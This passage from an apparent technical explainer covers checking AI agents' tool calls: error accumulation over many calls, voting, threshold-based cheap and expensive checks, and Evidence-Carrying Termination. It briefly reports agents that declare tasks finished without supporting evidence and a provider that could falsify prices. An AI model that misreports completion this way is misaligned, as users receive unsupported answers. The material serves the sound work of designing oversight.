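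A reviewer's error rate depends on how much effort she spends on each check, how much she has to keep in mind and how well she knows the subject. Fatigue limits the number of checks she can do. Splitting a review into small steps helps only if each step becomes easy enough to make up for the smaller share of effort it gets. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five random checks of a matrix product meet both targets, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same effort does not. They assumed the difficulty of each task rather than measuring it on people.

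The same problem affects the 59 letters. If the reader disagrees with 1% of correct labels and rejects a collection after a single disagreement, she will reject a perfectly labelled one about 45% of the time. If she instead reads 190 letters and allows up to four disagreements, she will accept a perfectly labelled collection about 96% of the time and one with 5% wrong labels about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that she notices every wrong label and judges the 190th letter as carefully as the first.

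## How do checks add up over many tool calls?

An agent that reports the yearly returns of 50 funds has to choose and run a tool at least 50 times, and a single mistake puts a wrong number in the report. Proofs of execution stay reliable over that many calls, but even a small error rate in choosing tools makes the report as a whole unreliable.

### Fifty proofs and fifty choices

Suppose each execution comes with a proof whose soundness error is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Let Aᵢ be the event that execution i is false and its proof still passes. By the union bound, the probability of at least one such event is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

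Pr[A₁ or … or A₅₀] ≤ Pr[A₁] + … + Pr[A₅₀] ≤ 50 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

This sum is less than one in ten billion. It can be too high, because it counts a run with two such events twice, but never too low, so the bound holds even if a provider coordinates its false executions. For proofs that a provider can retry in private, the 2⁻⁴⁰ must already account for every attempt the provider could make.

If a model makes 50 tool choices and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, the report would contain at least one wrong choice, even with flawless proofs that all 50 calls were executed correctly. The union bound only limits the chance of a wrong choice to 50 × 2%, or 100%. For the union bound to guarantee a chance of at most 5%, each choice would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

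False alarms also accumulate over many checks, as they do for a human reviewer. *E-valuator* (2025) addresses this with a statistical test that tracks an agent's scores throughout a run and limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run rather than for each call.

### When errors come together

If each report involves 50 choices and 98% of all choices are right, the share of reports with no wrong choices could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 0% if every report contains exactly one wrong choice, and 98% if 2% of reports get all 50 choices wrong and account for all the errors.

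A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose half of all tasks are clearly worded and cause no errors, while the other half cause errors in 4% of choices. The average error rate is still 2%, but all 50 choices are right in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96⁵⁰, or about 56%, of reports, compared with 36% when errors are independent. The reports that fail contain more errors on average.

Success falls faster than 0.98ⁿ only if the first error becomes more likely as the task goes on. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expected correlation to make agents decline faster on long tasks, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, but this only adds errors to a run that already failed at the first one.

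We can't tell from success rates at different task lengths whether this happens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. He later concluded that the risk declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same success rates can come from a constant, falling or rising risk. In the example with clear and unclear tasks, runs that go a long time without an error are mostly on clear tasks, so the risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

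Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In that example, two runs of a task both succeed about 51% of the time. If every task had the same 56% success rate, both runs would succeed only 32% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and found signs of a rising risk for five models in an older release, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with that data. A more immediate use for a verifier is to find which tasks cause most of the failures.

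*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether the open model gpt-oss-120b could compute MD5, a hash function, through 196 exact tool calls, copying intermediate values from one call to the next. If each call were 99% accurate and errors were independent, 14% of runs would succeed. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that gave an answer were correct (62%). Another 71 runs gave no answer, and including them lowers the rate to 20%. Some of those 71 were aborted development runs, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the success rate. Seven long runs failed in the same way, by skipping rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, which a program could detect by counting the rounds in the log.

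### Errors that later steps correct

The 36% applies if nobody corrects a wrong choice. If a check catches 90% of wrong choices and each retry is as accurate as the first attempt, the chance that all 50 final choices are right is about 90%. If the check catches half of the wrong choices, the chance is 60%.

Agents often fail to make such corrections themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Even when an agent noticed a problem and changed its plan, it typically kept the false belief that had caused the problem. None of the seven responses fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents recover successfully. A language model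 annotated the runs, and no human has checked a sample of the annotations yet.

In most of these runs, the errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, so an early check could have saved much of the later work. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that re-grounding an agent in its sources about every nine steps was enough to control the accumulated error in their tests.

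Voting can correct errors at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 98% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 118,000 steps, and all 50 steps are right 99.96% of the time. The researchers used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, in more than a million steps without an error.

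The method requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. In the earlier example, the model gave "mean" a probability of 73% and "compound" 27%. With k = 3, voting would reduce the chance of choosing the compound tool to about 5%.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

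### Where to spend a limited budget

A verifier that can't check everything should start with the calls where checking prevents the most damage per dollar spent. Suppose 49 calls look up prices, one makes a payment, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. A wrong price costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $10,000. A check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of 18 cents per price lookup and $180 on the payment. If each check costs $1, only the payment is worth checking.

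This calculation applies to honest mistakes. A dishonest provider that knows the plan can falsify the prices instead, so the verifier should also check some prices at random.

Checks that take almost no compute, such as schema and permission rules, should run first. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) uses such rules to discard steps that break explicit constraints, and reserves a limited number of compute-heavy checks for the remaining steps.

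Many cheap checks return a score instead of a clear yes or no. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use two thresholds. Their algorithm accepts a response with a score above the upper threshold, rejects one below the lower threshold, and sends the rest to an expensive check, such as a human expert. It controls two kinds of error:

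- incorrect acceptance, the share of wrong responses that it accepts without the expensive check;
- incorrect rejection, the share of correct responses that it rejects without the expensive check.

The algorithm starts without knowing good thresholds and has to learn them. It sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring responses to the expensive check as well, since otherwise it would never find out that it had accepted a wrong one. Let τ be the upper threshold, α the target for incorrect acceptance, η the step size, and q the probability of the expensive check for a response with that score. Whenever the expensive check finds a wrong response, the algorithm

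- raises τ by η(1 − α)/q if the response had scored above τ;
- lowers τ by ηα/q if it had not.

These movements cancel out on average when a share α of the wrong responses scores above τ. Dividing by q compensates for the wrong responses that the algorithm didn't check. The lower threshold works the same way, with a target β for incorrect rejections.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both errors stay below their targets plus a margin, without assuming anything about the model, the questions or the quality of the quick check. But the margin shrinks slowly. With q = 10%, η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong responses and 1 point after a million. The guarantee is therefore useful for a service that handles many requests, but not for a single report with 50 calls.

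In one experiment, a model solved Sudoku puzzles, and the system checked each proposed digit.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm needed 46% fewer resource-intensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight score was less informative. There, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks.

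Both guarantees hold on average over all responses. An algorithm that accepts 1% of wrong responses overall could accept none of the wrong prices and a much larger share of the wrong payments. Payments should therefore have their own thresholds or always go to the more thorough check.

### Deciding that the task is finished

The agent usually decides when to stop, and it may declare the report finished after 49 funds. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which lets an agent finish only with evidence for every required value:

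1. A trusted source, not the agent, writes the requirements. They list the values that the answer must contain, the subject and dates of each, the permitted calculations and the tolerance for rounding.
2. The system records a receipt for every tool call.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each value, the certificate cites receipts and names the calculation that produced the value.
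4. A program checks that no required value is missing, that every cited call succeeded, and that the receipts cover the right subject and dates.
5. The program repeats each calculation on the recorded data. If any result differs or any other check fails, the agent must continue.

A receipt for another fund would fail the fourth step. If the compound tool returned 9.54% and the model wrote 15%, the claim would fail the fifth. The replay closes a gap that Hu and colleagues left, since an intact receipt alone doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. But ECT can only replay calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings, so a compound rate would have to be added.

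Liu first tested ECT on 36 artificial tasks, each with eight different faults, such as a missing value or a receipt for the wrong date. The agent should not have finished in any of these 288 cases. ECT never let it finish, while the core of an existing stopping check did so in 252 cases, which was no better than accepting the agent's word whenever it said it was done. A language model that read the whole record let the agent finish in 56 cases, but also withheld approval from half of the 36 tasks when they had no faults. The faults closely match ECT's checks, so this result doesn't show how ECT would handle unexpected faults.

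In a second test, agents continued from finished and unfinished tasks, with 66 runs of each in the main analysis. ECT never stopped an unfinished task too early, while the full version of the existing check did so in 40 of 66 runs. ECT also completed slightly more runs with proper evidence, 97 of 132 compared with 92. Since it accepted all 66 finished tasks, it must have completed only 31 of the unfinished ones. In the other 35, it prevented an unsupported answer but left the user without a result. ECT added about 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run.

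These checks depend on the requirements being complete and correct. If the requirements list only 49 of the 50 funds, the agent can finish without the last one. If they permit the mean for "average yearly return", the certificate for 15% is valid. Liu didn't measure how often people write incomplete requirements, but in one test, when the program no longer checked that every required value was present, it accepted all 36 answers with a missing part. Like the method of Hu and colleagues, ECT requires trusting the software that records the receipts.

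### A design for the investment example

The investment example can combine several of these checks. Suppose the user trusts neither the model nor its provider, and the fund's server signs its responses. She runs a small checking program on her own device, and it works in this order:

1. It displays the sentence "You want the constant yearly rate that turns the first value into the last." If she agrees, this becomes the requirement.
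2. It obtains the signed year-end values through the provider and checks the signature, the fund, the dates and a new random number that it supplied with the request.
3. It receives the model's answer r and tests whether 100 × (1 + r)² is 120 within the rounding tolerance, and whether r is at least −100%.
4. If the answer passes, the program displays the number itself, so the model can't change it in the final text. Otherwise it asks for another attempt.

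| Step | Check | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Question | She confirms the sentence | Her understanding of it |
| Tool choice | Permission rules limit what tools may do; the equation tests the answer | The rules cover every harmful action, and the provider enforces them |
| Arguments | The program takes 100 and 120 from the signed response | The fund reports true values |
| Execution | The equation makes a proof unnecessary | The checking program |
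| Tool result | The equation exposes any change that matters | The checking program |
| Reported answer | The program displays the number that passed | The checking program |

The user doesn't need a compute-heavy proof of the model's run, because 15% fails the equation whichever model chose the tool. If the tool simulated ten thousand portfolios, no simple equation could test the result, and the user would rely on a proof of execution instead.

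The program can also calculate both averages itself and ask the user to confirm the sentence only if the averages differ.

The main remaining risks are a false value from the fund and a misunderstanding in the first step. A second, independent source for the year-end values would reduce the first risk. The second risk grows much more slowly over many calls than the risk from separate tool choices, because one confirmation can cover all 50 funds. If the user confirms the wrong definition 2% of the time, the report uses the wrong kind of average 2% of the time. With 50 separate choices at the same error rate, at least one would be wrong 64% of the time. But if the user confirms the wrong definition, all 50 returns use the wrong kind of average and still pass the check.
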